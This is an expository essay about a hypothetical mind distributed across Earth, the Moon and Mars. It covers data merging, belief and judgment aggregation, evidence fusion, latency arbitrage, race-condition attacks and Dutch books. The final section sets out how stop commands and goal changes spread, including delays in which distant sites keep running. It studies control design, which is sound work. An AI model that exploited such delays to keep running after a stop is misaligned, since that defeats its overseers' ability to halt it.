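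Version vectors can report a conflict where none exists, for instance when two sites independently record the same repair. They can also miss real conflicts. If Earth cancels a trip while Mars buys fuel for it, the sites have changed different items, so the vectors show no conflict. In *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011) say that concurrent updates conflict if each may be correct alone but together they would break an invariant.

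The simplest way to settle a conflict is "last writer wins", which gives all sites the same value by keeping the update with the later timestamp and discarding the other. A system can instead keep both versions and leave the choice to whoever next reads the item, but the mind then has no single view of the matter until it chooses.

Shapiro and colleagues studied data types that need no such choice. In one form of these conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, each site changes its own replica freely and occasionally sends its whole state to another site, which merges it with its own. The possible states must have a partial order in which any two states x and y have a least upper bound x ⊔ y, the lowest state that is at least as high as both. Merging computes this bound, and no update may move a replica down the order. It follows that merging is commutative, associative and idempotent:

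x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x

(x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z)

x ⊔ x = x

The first property means it doesn't matter whose state a site starts from. The second lets the Moon site combine Earth's news with its own before passing it on. The third makes duplicate messages harmless. As long as updates keep getting through, any two replicas that have received the same ones will be in the same state, even if other sites have crashed.

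A set that only grows is a CRDT, with union as its merge. A CRDT counter keeps a separate entry for each site, which only that site may increase. A merge takes the larger number for each entry, and the counter's value is the sum of the entries. If sites instead merged by adding their totals, a repeated message would add the same total again.

Replicas can also converge on a state that no site would endorse. Suppose the mind keeps its plans for the ship in a set, and when one site adds a plan while another removes it, the addition wins. The ship can go to Ceres or carry medicine to Mars, but not both. During a blackout, Earth adds the Ceres trip and then removes the medicine trip, while Mars adds the medicine trip and then removes the Ceres trip. After the merge, every replica contains both plans, though each site had rejected one of them. Running the four operations one at a time could not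 have produced this result, because each site removes a plan after adding one, so the last operation would be a removal. If removals won instead, the merged set would be empty and the ship would stay in dock, though both sites wanted it to fly. The three properties of the merge guarantee that the replicas agree, but they don't guarantee invariant confluence.

### Revising a belief and merging several

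Although a set can hold two incompatible plans, a coherent view of the world can't include two contradictory beliefs. Logicians distinguish two ways to resolve the contradiction, revision and merging. In revision, the believer accepts the new information and gives up only as many existing beliefs as consistency requires. The standard theory of revision dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Merging combines several sources that disagree, none of which takes precedence.

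If the Moon site has inspected the hull and Mars has only an old report, Mars should revise its belief when the Moon's report arrives. If Earth and Mars each formed a view during the blackout on equally good grounds, they should merge their views. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, report an argument by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang that there is no reason to prefer the latest of several reports about a world that isn't changing. A site should weigh the reports by their reliability. This is a good objection to using "last writer wins" for beliefs, except where the thing reported may have changed between reports.

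Konieczny and Pino Pérez published a theory of merging under constraints in 2002. A merging operator takes a group of belief sets and a constraint, such as the rule that the ship can make only one trip. These are its main postulates:

- The result satisfies the constraint, and it is consistent if the constraint is.
- If all the beliefs are consistent with one another and with the constraint, the result simply combines them.
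- Only the content of the beliefs matters, and not their wording.
- When two belief sets each satisfy the constraint, the merge favours neither.
- If two groups would each accept some of the same outcomes, the groups together accept exactly those outcomes.

AGM revision is a special case of merging, in which the operator merges a single belief set and the new information serves as the constraint. According to *Compositional Belief Update* (2014), Meyer argued for dropping two postulates from an earlier version of the merging postulates, because many plausible ways of merging don't obey them.

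A standard method of merging measures how far each permitted outcome is from what each party holds, by counting the basic statements on which they differ. Konieczny and Pino Pérez apply it to four owners of a block of flats, who may build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more will raise the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and don't mind about the rent. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no increase. Owner 4 wants the court and the car park without an increase, which is impossible. These are the distances for some of the permitted outcomes:

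| Outcome | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, higher rent | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Court and car park, higher rent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Court only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Car park only, same rent | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Nothing, same rent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A majority operator picks the outcome with the lowest total distance from what the owners wanted, so they build everything. An arbitration operator compares the largest distances first, to avoid leaving any owner too far from what they wanted. Its result is that they build either the court or the car park, but it leaves open which. Both operators satisfy every postulate. Two minds could therefore have the same beliefs as each other at every site before reuniting, merge them according to the postulates, and still end up with different beliefs.

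### The discursive dilemma

It might seem simpler for the sites to vote on each statement separately. Suppose the mind's rule is that the ship may launch if and only if the hull is sound and the pilot is fit, and the sites hold these views:

| Site | Hull sound? | Pilot fit? | May launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moon | Yes | No | No |
| Mars | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

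Each site's view is consistent and follows the rule, but the majority view doesn't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. No procedure can always give a complete and consistent result if it accepts any consistent views, counts all sites equally, and decides every statement by the same rule from the votes on that statement alone. The study of such procedures is closely related to belief merging, and *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) reports a correspondence between the postulates of merging and the properties of these procedures.

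Merging by distance avoids the contradiction because it compares whole views. Only four outcomes satisfy the launch rule. The three that each match one site's view have a total distance of 4, and the fourth, with a cracked hull and an unfit pilot, has a total of 5. The first three therefore tie under majority merging, and they also tie under arbitration. The mind can conclude only that one of its sites is right, which is consistent but doesn't settle whether to launch. It could vote on the hull and the pilot and then apply the rule, which would launch the ship, or vote only on the launch, which would keep it where it is. For an action it can't undo, voting only on the launch seems safer.

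The usual reason for trusting a majority on matters of fact is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches zero as the number of voters grows. The sites of one mind rarely judge independently, because they formed many of their beliefs from the same memories.

### Evidence that both sites already had

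Suppose the mind starts with even odds that the hull is sound. Before the blackout, Earth and Mars both learn an inspection result that is four times as likely if the hull is sound as if it isn't, so both sites move to odds of 4 to 1. During the blackout, Earth gets further evidence favoring soundness by 3 to 1, and Mars gets evidence favoring it by 2 to 1. If the three pieces of evidence are independent given the hull's actual condition, Earth now has odds of 12 to 1 and Mars has odds of 8 to 1.

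The right odds for the reunited mind are 4 × 3 × 2, or 24 to 1. If the sites multiply their current odds, they get 96 to 1, because each figure already includes the inspection. The mind would put the chance of a cracked hull at about 1 in 100 when it should be 1 in 25. Dagan and Ahmed (2021), in *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion*, give the exact correction, which is to divide by what the sites concluded from the evidence they shared:

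merged odds = (12 × 8) / 4 = 24.

Without the correction, the error grows each time the sites merge. If both adopted odds of 96 to 1 and merged again with no new evidence, they would reach 9,216 to 1. Engineers call this rumour propagation. It happens because multiplying odds is not idempotent, so combining a belief with a copy of itself strengthens it. Under the corrected rule, the second merge gives 24 × 24 / 24, which leaves the odds at 24 to 1, because by then the sites share all their evidence.

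To apply the correction, a site must identify the evidence it shares with the other. It could keep a full pedigree of every piece of evidence, though Dagan and Ahmed consider this impractical in large, changing networks. Another method, the channel filter, records what has passed along each link, but it works only if information can't circle back to its sender. That condition fails here because Earth, the Moon and Mars can all exchange messages directly, so the Moon site might pass on a report from Earth that Mars had already received.

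*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes a third approach, in which each site sends only the evidence it has added to a common starting point. Earth would send 3 to 1, Mars would send 2 to 1, and each site would multiply both into the 4 to 1 they agreed on before the blackout. The result is exactly what one site would have concluded from all the raw measurements. A repeated message would still count twice, but the design of the CRDT counter can prevent that. Each site keeps a separate entry for each site's evidence, replaces an entry only with a newer version, and multiplies the entries when it needs the odds.

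If nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, engineers often use covariance intersection. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, explain it for estimates that come with a variance, the expected squared error. For two independent estimates of a single quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the best combination has a variance P given by 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂. Covariance intersection uses a weighted average instead:

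1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1.

As long as neither original estimate is overconfident, the merged one won't be either, whatever the overlap. But it may be no more accurate than the better original. With variances of 1 and 4, P is smallest at ω = 1, which keeps the better estimate and ignores the other. Merging helps more when each estimate is accurate where the other isn't. If Earth's estimate of the ship's position is accurate in one direction and Mars's is equally accurate in the direction at right angles, the merged estimate is better than either, though its variance is twice what it would be if the sites knew that their errors were independent.

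*Distributed Fusion with Multi-Bernoulli Filter based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2016) describes a general version of the method, which takes a weighted geometric mean of the two probability distributions. With equal weights, odds of 12 to 1 and 8 to 1 combine to about 9.8 to 1, well below the correct 24 to 1. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) rewrites covariance intersection as adding both sites' information and then subtracting a guess at the shared part. In this example, the guess is about 9.8 to 1, but the sites shared only 4 to 1.

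Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, agree that covariance intersection is often too cautious, and show that a system can do better if it has partial information about how its estimates depend on one another. A mind coming out of a blackout has some of this information. Its sites exchanged no messages while the Sun blocked contact, so if they were gathering evidence from separate sources, any overlap must date from before the blackout. The sites can use this fact only if they remember what they believed when the blackout began.

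### How much history a merge needs

If Earth and Mars had kept only their latest odds of 12 to 1 and 8 to 1, they couldn't work out the correct combined odds. These would be 24 to 1 if both figures included the same evidence worth 4 to 1, but 96 to 1 if they had no evidence in common. Landers and Kramer prove a similar result, which they call the retention bound, about the order of events.

Suppose the mind's records contain a promise from Earth to give Ito the ship, a promise from Mars to give it to Okafor, and a note from the Moon site. Earth may have promised first, and Mars may have read about that promise in the note and deliberately promised the ship to Okafor instead. Or Mars may have promised first, and Earth may have read about it in the note and overruled it. Only the note connects the promises, so if a site deletes the record of what led to the note and what followed from it before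 settling the order of the promises, both histories leave the same records. Any fixed rule for ordering them will then be wrong for one of the histories, and a random choice will sometimes be wrong, so the mind could keep a promise it had knowingly replaced.

A site can safely delete the note's text, since only the note's links to other events matter here. Landers and Kramer call the bound folklore among database researchers and say their contribution is to extend it to every system that works by messages. They also prove that the loss can be permanent. If a site copies a belief as a bare value, the copy carries only as much history as the site had to see to read the belief, and no later copying can restore the rest.

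The longer the parts are separated, the more information the mind has to keep. It would need a record of every change to an item to put the changes in order afterwards, but only the latest version from each site to choose a current value, because each site's later changes replace its earlier ones.

Landers and Kramer also determine when two views can merge. Histories combine easily, because if Earth's history includes the causes of everything in it and Mars's does too, so does the combined history. Two views with such complete histories can merge exactly when they never put the same two updates in opposite orders, counting only the pairs that the target consistency model requires the mind to order. A model that requires no order for concurrent updates therefore allows every such merge. If the model requires one order for each item, only disagreements about the order of updates to the same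 item prevent a merge. If it requires a single order for everything, the sites must have all their shared updates in the same order.

Suppose both sites have received both promises, but Earth has recorded Ito as the earlier borrower and Mars has recorded Okafor. No single history of the ship's borrowers can include both records, so the mind must either refuse to say who came first or stop requiring one order. It can avoid this choice by setting a tie-break rule in advance, such as Lamport's ranking of the sites.

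The theorem covers only whether records fit together, and the mind needs more than that. If Earth has recorded only the promise to Ito and Mars only the promise to Okafor, there is no pair of updates they could disagree about. By Landers and Kramer's test, the two views merge perfectly, even though the reunited mind has promised the same ship to both Ito and Okafor.

### Values and intentions that diverged

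Sites can have different intentions without having drifted apart. Parfit points out that a person about to divide into two could plan to continue his present career as one of the resulting people and to try something new as the other. A mind could likewise decide before a blackout that its Earth site will explore while its Mars site trades. When contact resumes, both sites will have carried out a single plan.

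The closest case in Parfit's article to merging aims that really have diverged is fusion, in which two people become one. Parfit likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, while the other person likes Giotto and intends to visit Padua, so the person they become can have both tastes and make both trips. But other desires conflict, as when Parfit always votes Labour and the other person always votes Conservative, and the result is a floating voter. As with the empty set of plans for the ship, the merge produces something neither side wanted. Parfit doesn't think this has to count as death, since many people welcome treatments that change their desires, and two people could choose each other for fusion as carefully as they would for marriage.

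Konieczny and Pino Pérez's postulates apply to goals as well as beliefs. Later evidence can correct a merged belief that is false, but it makes little sense to ask which of two goals is true. Whether a merge of goals succeeds depends largely on whether the parties accept it.

Sites with different aims also have a motive to misreport them. If Earth wants the ship to spend 20 percent of its time on science and Mars wants 60 percent, a mind that takes the average will spend 40 percent. But if Mars claims to want 100 percent, the average rises to the 60 percent it actually wants. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report that very few merging methods prevent such manipulation, as similar results about voting would suggest. Sites that differ only about facts, and want the truth, have no reason to misreport their evidence. When a site would misstate its aims to get a better result, "bargain" is a more accurate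 word than "merge".

In a bargain, each side keeps its own aims and accepts terms, for instance that Earth has the ship in odd months and Mars in even ones. Every replica of the agreement may be identical, even though each site would prefer different terms and might reopen the matter if its position improved. Bargaining also needs a fuller account of what each side might accept. In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, Mary wants a small, cheap car that isn't German. Peter is undecided between a small, expensive German car and a big, cheap one from elsewhere. Most merging operators select a cheap car that isn't German, ignoring Peter's first option because his second is closer to Mary's wishes. Operators designed for negotiation also keep the compromises between Mary's wishes and his first option, in case he chooses that one. When a mind's Mars site is undecided, the merge should likewise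 keep compromises with each of the site's options, so that the site can still choose between them.

Parfit gives two reasons for counting the divided exam candidate as one person: the mind soon reunites, and there is only one body. If the division were permanent and the halves developed differently, he writes, the point of speaking of one person "would start to disappear". A mind on Earth and Mars already lacks the single body, so much depends on how long its sites are apart and how much they change. After a 20-day blackout, they might disagree about the ship and still accept a common procedure for settling the disagreement. After fifty years apart, Mars might have aims that it would not submit to any such procedure, and the means to pursue them alone. Earth and Mars would then be two minds, even if the radio link worked again and their replicas agreed on every fact. They could still choose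 to become one, but that would be a fusion of two people rather than a reunion.

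## How outsiders can exploit parts that are out of date

A mind can lose money from differences between its sites long before the sites' aims differ. If the Mars site doesn't yet know what the Moon site knows, an outsider may be able to profit from its ignorance. The best evidence on how this works comes from financial markets, where traders make money from prices that are a few millionths of a second out of date.

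### Taking a stale quote

A quote is a standing offer to buy or sell at a stated price. Firms called market makers post both kinds and earn the spread, the difference between the two prices. When news changes what a share is worth, a quote stays at the old price until the market maker cancels it. Anyone whose order arrives before then can buy the share for less than it is worth or sell it for more. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

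Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, presented a model in which other firms can trade against a market maker's out-of-date quote even when the market maker is as fast as they are. Suppose that N equally fast firms see the same public news at the same instant. One of them tries to cancel its quote, and the other N − 1 try to trade against it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so each firm has the same chance of being first, and the market maker loses with probability (N − 1)/N, or four times out of five when there are five firms.

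Market makers recover these losses by charging ordinary customers a wider spread. Let c be the rate at which ordinary customers arrive, each paying half the spread s. Let n be the rate of news that makes a quote worth sniping, and L the average loss when somebody snipes it. In equilibrium,

c × s/2 = n × L.

At this spread, a fast firm earns as much from posting quotes as from sniping them, and a market maker too slow to win any race breaks even. Market makers may also offer to trade less when sniping becomes more common, as *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) predicts.

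Budish and colleagues blame the design of the market, which treats time as continuous and processes orders one by one as they arrive. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second and then settles them together at one price.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the full record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015. It contained about 2.2 billion messages on the shares of 350 large companies. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same quote, some succeeded and some failed, and the second message came too soon to be a response to the first. The last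 condition makes the attempts concurrent in roughly Lamport's sense.

Shares in the hundred largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, small random delays inside the exchange let the later message win. The races in an average share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. A trader taking the quote won about nine races in ten, and the market maker cancelled in time in the rest.

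The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping costs 0.42 basis points of everything traded (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), and that ending it would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. They estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. The global figure is less certain than the London ones because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015.

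Later evidence is less complete. *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026) cites a 2023 study of British dark pools, private trading venues that take their prices from public exchanges. High-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 percent of the trades made there at stale prices. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports gaps of a few microseconds between trades on a Chicago futures exchange. Its leading explanation is that traders were racing each other, but the public data don't include the failed attempts that would confirm this.

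An older American study by Bartlett and McCrary found much smaller sums. The official US best price combines the quotes of many exchanges and matched the price from faster direct feeds 97 percent of the time. Traders who exploited the difference gained $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading, or about 0.04 basis points. That is a tenth of the London figure, but it covers only one kind of latency arbitrage. Borrill replies that the size of the gap is irrelevant, because distant exchanges have no single current price for the official one to match. He may be right about the definition, but the size of the gap still determines how much anyone can lose.

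### Trading from a point between two exchanges

London's races all end at one exchange. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, instead consider two distant exchanges, X and Y, whose prices tend to move together. When the prices drift apart, a trader can buy at the cheaper exchange, sell at the dearer one and wait for the gap to close. Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface between opposite points, so the gap may shrink before the orders arrive. Wissner-Gross and Freer calculate that the best place to send both orders from is usually somewhere in between. For sudden price movements of similar size in opposite directions, its distance from X in light-time is

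t = τ × a_Y / (a_X + a_Y),

where τ is the light-time between the exchanges, and a_X and a_Y are the speeds at which their prices return to normal. If X's price recovers three times as fast as Y's, the best position is a quarter of the way from X to Y. They mapped these positions for every pair of 52 major exchanges, and many were in the ocean. The map comes from a model with simplified prices, and they didn't test whether anyone could make money there.

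Without anyone in the middle, two offices, one at each exchange, could carry out any strategy they had arranged in advance. But neither exchange could check in real time that a large purchase at one matched a sale at the other, so both would require the trader to hold capital against a large loss. An auditor at an office in the middle could certify both orders as they left.

A trader halfway between Earth and Mars hears from a mind's sites on both planets before the sites hear from each other, but can't get an order to either site before it learns the other's price. Suppose the planets are 20 light-minutes apart and, at noon, the Earth site quotes a lower price than the Mars site for the same cargo. The trader sees both quotes at 12:10 and sends an order to each site. The orders arrive at 12:20, at the same time as each site's news of the other's price. A site that reads messages from the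 other site before dealing with customers can therefore correct its price in time.

### How an outsider can gain when nothing outruns light

An outsider's message can't arrive before a direct message that the mind sends at the same moment from the same place. But a mind's messages are often late or indirect, and some tricks don't depend on new information.

Suppose the mind sells guarantees that its ship will be ready in spring. A customer pays $10 and receives $100 if the ship isn't ready. At noon, when the Moon site finds the crack in the hull, a mechanic at the dock sees it too and radios a friend on Mars. If the Moon site spends five minutes confirming the crack before reporting it, the friend has five minutes to buy guarantees from the Mars site before that site learns of the crack.

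Rules that keep beliefs coherent can lengthen this opportunity. When the Moon's report of the crack got lost, causal consistency made the Mars site hold back news of the cancelled trip for 39 minutes. Anyone on Mars who had heard about the cancellation from Earth could have bought guarantees throughout that time. Linearizability creates a different opportunity if the sites use the method with instantaneous reads, in which they all switch from "fit" to "unfit" at 12:20. Until then, the Moon site would keep selling guarantees for a ship whose crack anyone at the dock could see.

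An outsider can also get news before the mind does. Suppose a shipyard near Venus burns down, which makes every ship more valuable, and the mind gets its news from Venus through Earth. With the planets in suitable positions, the news takes 6 minutes to reach Earth and another 20 to reach Mars. A trader's direct message from Venus to Mars takes 15 minutes, which leaves 11 minutes to hire the mind's ship at the old price.

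Accomplices can exploit the mind without any news passing between planets. Ito on Earth and Okafor on Mars can agree months ahead to each ask at noon for the ship on the same dates, with a contract that pays $50 if the mind breaks its promise. The mind can keep only one promise, so it will owe one of them $50. Neither request depends on a message from the other planet, so thinking faster or reporting sooner can't help either site detect the plan before it answers.

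Traders in London who exploit stale quotes need specialized machines because each quote is stale for only microseconds. If a mind had a site on Mars, a person with a radio might have twenty minutes to exploit whichever part was out of date.

### Attacks on online shops

Computer criminals already use the accomplices' method. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) describes an account that holds $100 and receives two requests at once to withdraw $99. Each request checks the balance before the other reduces it, so both succeed and $198 leaves the account. In March 2014 an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and moved coins between accounts before the balances changed. Flexcoin lost all the bitcoins it held and shut down.

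Warszawski and Bailis then studied twelve programs that about two million websites used to run online shops. They recorded how each program used its database during normal activity, and worked out which combinations of simultaneous requests could produce results that would be impossible if the requests were handled one at a time. They found and verified 22 weaknesses. Some let a customer spend the same gift card many times or steal goods at checkout, and others corrupted the shop's stock records.

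Five of the weaknesses arose because the database used weak isolation, which let simultaneous transactions interfere with one another. The other 17 would have remained under the strictest isolation setting, because the programmers hadn't put the check and the change that depended on it into one transaction. Similarly, a linearizable mind can promise its ship twice if it checks that the ship is free in one step and promises it in another.

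Most of these shops had too few customers for the errors to show up in normal use, but an attacker can deliberately create the coincidence that causes them. So how often a mind's plans fail by chance is a poor guide to what it could lose. A conflict that would occur by chance once in a thousand promises could occur every time if an outsider chose the moment.

### Dutch books against a divided mind

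A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Philosophers use it to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) explains that such bets reveal a kind of inconsistency, because somebody who would accept each bet alone would refuse them as a bundle.

A mind with out-of-date parts can fall for this even if every site's beliefs are coherent. At 12:10 the Earth site has heard about the crack and gives the ship a 30 percent chance of flying in spring. The Mars site hasn't heard and gives it 80 percent. A bookmaker with an agent on each planet offers them these tickets:

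| Site | Price | Ticket pays $100 if | Value by the site's own odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | $70 | the ship flies | $80 |
| Earth | $60 | the ship doesn't fly | $70 |

Each site thinks it has gained $10, but together they have paid $130 for tickets that will return exactly $100, so the mind has lost $30. With higher prices, the bookmaker could have taken almost $50, which is the difference between the two sites' odds applied to a $100 ticket.

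*A Dutch book for group decision-making?* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2009) examines a similar trap. Three players each receive a black or white hat at random, in the dark. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so a bookmaker sells the group a bet that pays $4 if this is so, for $3. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and for her the chance has fallen to 1/2. The bookmaker offers to buy the bet back from her for $2. If she agrees, the group has lost $1 whatever colours the hats are.

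Rabinowicz and Bovens argue that she should refuse, even though $2 is a fair price by her own odds. If all three hats match, selling is profitable, but all three players will offer to sell and she has only a one-in-three chance of being chosen. If they don't match, she is the only one to offer, so she is certain to make the sale and lose $2. Her expected result is

½ × (−$2) + ½ × ⅓ × $2 = −$0.67.

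Holding back is also best if she cares only about the group's winnings. So the odds someone publicly offers needn't match her beliefs. The mind's sites could likewise keep their different beliefs but agree never to pay more than $50 for either ticket. The bookmaker could then no longer make a sure profit, but the sites would miss some good bets. Market makers protect themselves similarly by widening the spread.

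Giving every site the same odds isn't always enough to prevent exploitation. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) describes a hypothetical company whose board always averages its members' probabilities. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other half believes the reverse.

1. A stockbroker sells the board a bet for $20,000 that returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives this a chance of 5/9, so it looks profitable.
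2. The anvil factory fails. The broker now offers a bet for $18,000 that returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The members' average for this is 1/2, so the board buys it.
3. The board has spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000, whatever happens to the balloons.

No single member would have lost money this way. The board's original average implied that if anvils failed, balloons would have a 5/9 chance of success, because the members who doubted the anvils were the ones who believed in balloons. The board would have refused the second bet if it had kept that figure, but it averaged the members' opinions again and got 1/2. To be safe, a merging rule must give the same result whether the members update on new evidence before or after merging. Geometric averaging, which the general form of covariance intersection uses, does this.

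### What a sure loss shows about the mind

A mind open to a Dutch book may still be rational, and it may still be one agent. The charge of irrationality is doubtful even for an ordinary person. Christensen (1996) reports that many philosophers see no valid way to derive a limit on rational belief from guaranteed betting losses, partly because no clever bookmaker knows people's degrees of belief and can force them to bet. In the case of the ship, Earth and Mars each responded sensibly to the evidence they had. The mind would be at fault only if it knew about the delay and let its sites bet as though there were none.

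The second conclusion is weaker. If Earth and Mars were two people with separate money, they would simply have disagreed and placed opposite bets. One of them would win, and there would be no Dutch book. The $30 is a sure loss only because both tickets belong to the same owner. Rabinowicz and Bovens make the related point that a sure loss for a group needn't be worrying when each member is pursuing her own gain. The argument depends on some unity, so it can't be used to show that there is none.

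A better test is whether the mind would refuse the pair of tickets once one site knew about both offers. If it would, it lost the money because it lacked information. If the two sites still made their separate bets, the problem would be how the mind makes decisions, and a faster radio link wouldn't fix it.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it prevents | What remains open to attack | Main cost |
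|---|---|---|---|
| Batches settled at one site | Gains from arriving first within a batch | News from just before the deadline | No immediate answers |
| A limit on staleness | Deals based on very old news | Newer gaps and conflicting promises | No deals while news is late |
| One site for each kind of commitment | Conflicting promises | News that this site hasn't received | Slow answers elsewhere |

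Borrill explains batches using the ratio between how long a participant takes to decide and act and how long a signal takes to cross the market. When this ratio is far above one, small differences in arrival time don't matter. For high-speed traders, the ratio is about 1/10,000 between the most distant exchanges in New Jersey, but a batch interval of 100 milliseconds raises it to about 500. A mind spread across Earth and Mars would need about a week between batches to reach the same ratio.

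Shorter intervals would still help. If the mind auctioned the ship once a day on the Moon, an outsider with fresh news from Mars could exploit only events in the last 20 minutes before the deadline, or 1/72 of the day. The best interval depends partly on the customers. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a finding by Menkveld and Zoican that a faster exchange widens the spread only when news arrives often compared with ordinary traders. So a mind would have most reason to use batches for things that change value often and that few people ask for.

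*Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (Alqithami, 2026) proposes an auction that discounts bids with time to spare instead of delaying the nearest bidders. If a bid could have reached the auctioneer a time δ before the deadline, its value is multiplied by e^(−λδ), where λ sets the strength of the discount. With λ at 0.01 per minute, a $100 bid from the Moon with 20 minutes to spare would count as about $82 and lose to a $90 bid from Mars with none. This removes the advantage of being close, but sometimes gives the ship to someone who values it less. If news of a crack hasn't reached the auctioneer, the discount doesn't supply it.

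A limit on staleness stops a site from making commitments when its latest news from the other sites is too old. The Mars site's news from Earth and the Moon is always at least 20 minutes old at that distance, so a 15-minute limit would stop it from ever making a deal. A 25-minute limit would allow normal business, but the site would close five minutes after messages stopped arriving and stay closed until they resumed. Ito and Okafor could also still get conflicting promises in normal conditions. Borrill suggests that markets publish the age of the information behind each price. A mind could do the same and charge more when its information was older, though this might also tell outsiders when to attack.

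Giving one site sole authority over each kind of commitment defeats Ito and Okafor. If only the Moon site can promise the ship, at most one of their requests will succeed, whenever they send them. The site must also check its list and record the promise in a single step, as the example of the online shops shows. Customers on Mars would have to wait for an answer, and the Moon site could still sell too cheaply because of news that hadn't reached it. The mind can reduce that risk by assigning each kind of commitment to the site nearest the relevant news.

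Outsiders would then have a reason to move close to that site. Exchanges face this problem too, and they give customers in the same building cables of equal length so that none gains by being nearer. In the model of Budish and colleagues, equal cables don't protect a market maker, who still loses four out of five races against four equally fast rivals. A mind that sold guarantees at the dock would have the same problem, unless it always processed its own news first. Dividing its budget between the sites in advance would at least limit how much any one site could lose before the news arrived.

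## How changed goals and stop commands spread

An order to change goals or stop, whether from the mind itself or from its owners, travels no faster than other news. It may reach some sites late, and a site that hasn't received it carries on as before.

### A mark that can only be set

The simplest stop command is a mark that every site keeps with its other records. It starts as "running", and a site may change it to "stopped" but never back. When two sites compare copies, both keep "stopped" if either has it. The mark is about the smallest possible conflict-free data type. Repeated or reordered messages don't change the result, and two people on different planets can both order a stop without creating a conflict. A site can also obey the mark without coordinating with the others, because no later message can turn "stopped" back into "running".

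As long as messages keep getting through, every site that the others can reach will eventually stop, but this guarantee has no deadline. If Earth sets the mark at noon and Mars is 22 light-minutes away, the Mars site will run until at least 12:22. If the Sun blocks the signal, it may run for another 20 days. Stopped sites also have to keep passing the mark on, or one in the middle of a network could keep the command from reaching the sites behind it.

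A stop mark that never clears makes it hard to restart the mind. But if sites could clear it, Earth might send "stop" while Mars sends "resume", and a "last writer wins" rule could discard the stop. Numbering the runs avoids both problems. The mark stops run 7 permanently, and whoever has the authority to restart the mind begins run 8. A late copy of the stop command for run 7 can't affect run 8, and a site that receives notice of run 8 can treat run 7 as over, even if it never received the stop command.

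Finding out whether the whole mind has stopped is much harder, since that requires hearing from every site. Even then, an order that the Mars site sent to the ship at 12:21 could still be on its way. The standard test for the end of a distributed computation therefore requires that the computation is passive and that no messages are in transit, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes.

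### Changing a goal

Two changes of goal can conflict, unlike two orders to stop. Suppose the mind has been using its ship to carry medicine. Its site on Earth decides that the ship should earn money, and its site on Mars, before either has heard from the other, decides that it should survey asteroids. The mind then has to choose between the goals or combine them, which raises all the usual difficulties of reconciling sites that have diverged.

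A changed goal can do damage while it spreads, even if no site opposes it. If Earth switches the mind from stockpiling fuel to selling it, then for 22 minutes Earth will sell fuel while Mars buys it. A site that hasn't received a stop command at least keeps doing what the mind used to want, but a site with an old goal can undo the work of sites with the new one. Even after the new goal arrives, Mars may still have plans to buy fuel, because plans can outlive the beliefs and goals behind them.

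The mind could avoid this by stopping before it changes its goal. Earth ends the current run at noon, Mars receives the order to stop at 12:22, and its confirmation reaches Earth at 12:44. Earth then begins a new run with the new goal, which Mars joins at 13:06. No site works for the new goal while another works for the old one, as long as each site rechecks its old plans before using them. Each site is idle for 44 minutes, or much longer if one site is out of reach and the others must wait for its confirmation.

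### How gossip carries an update

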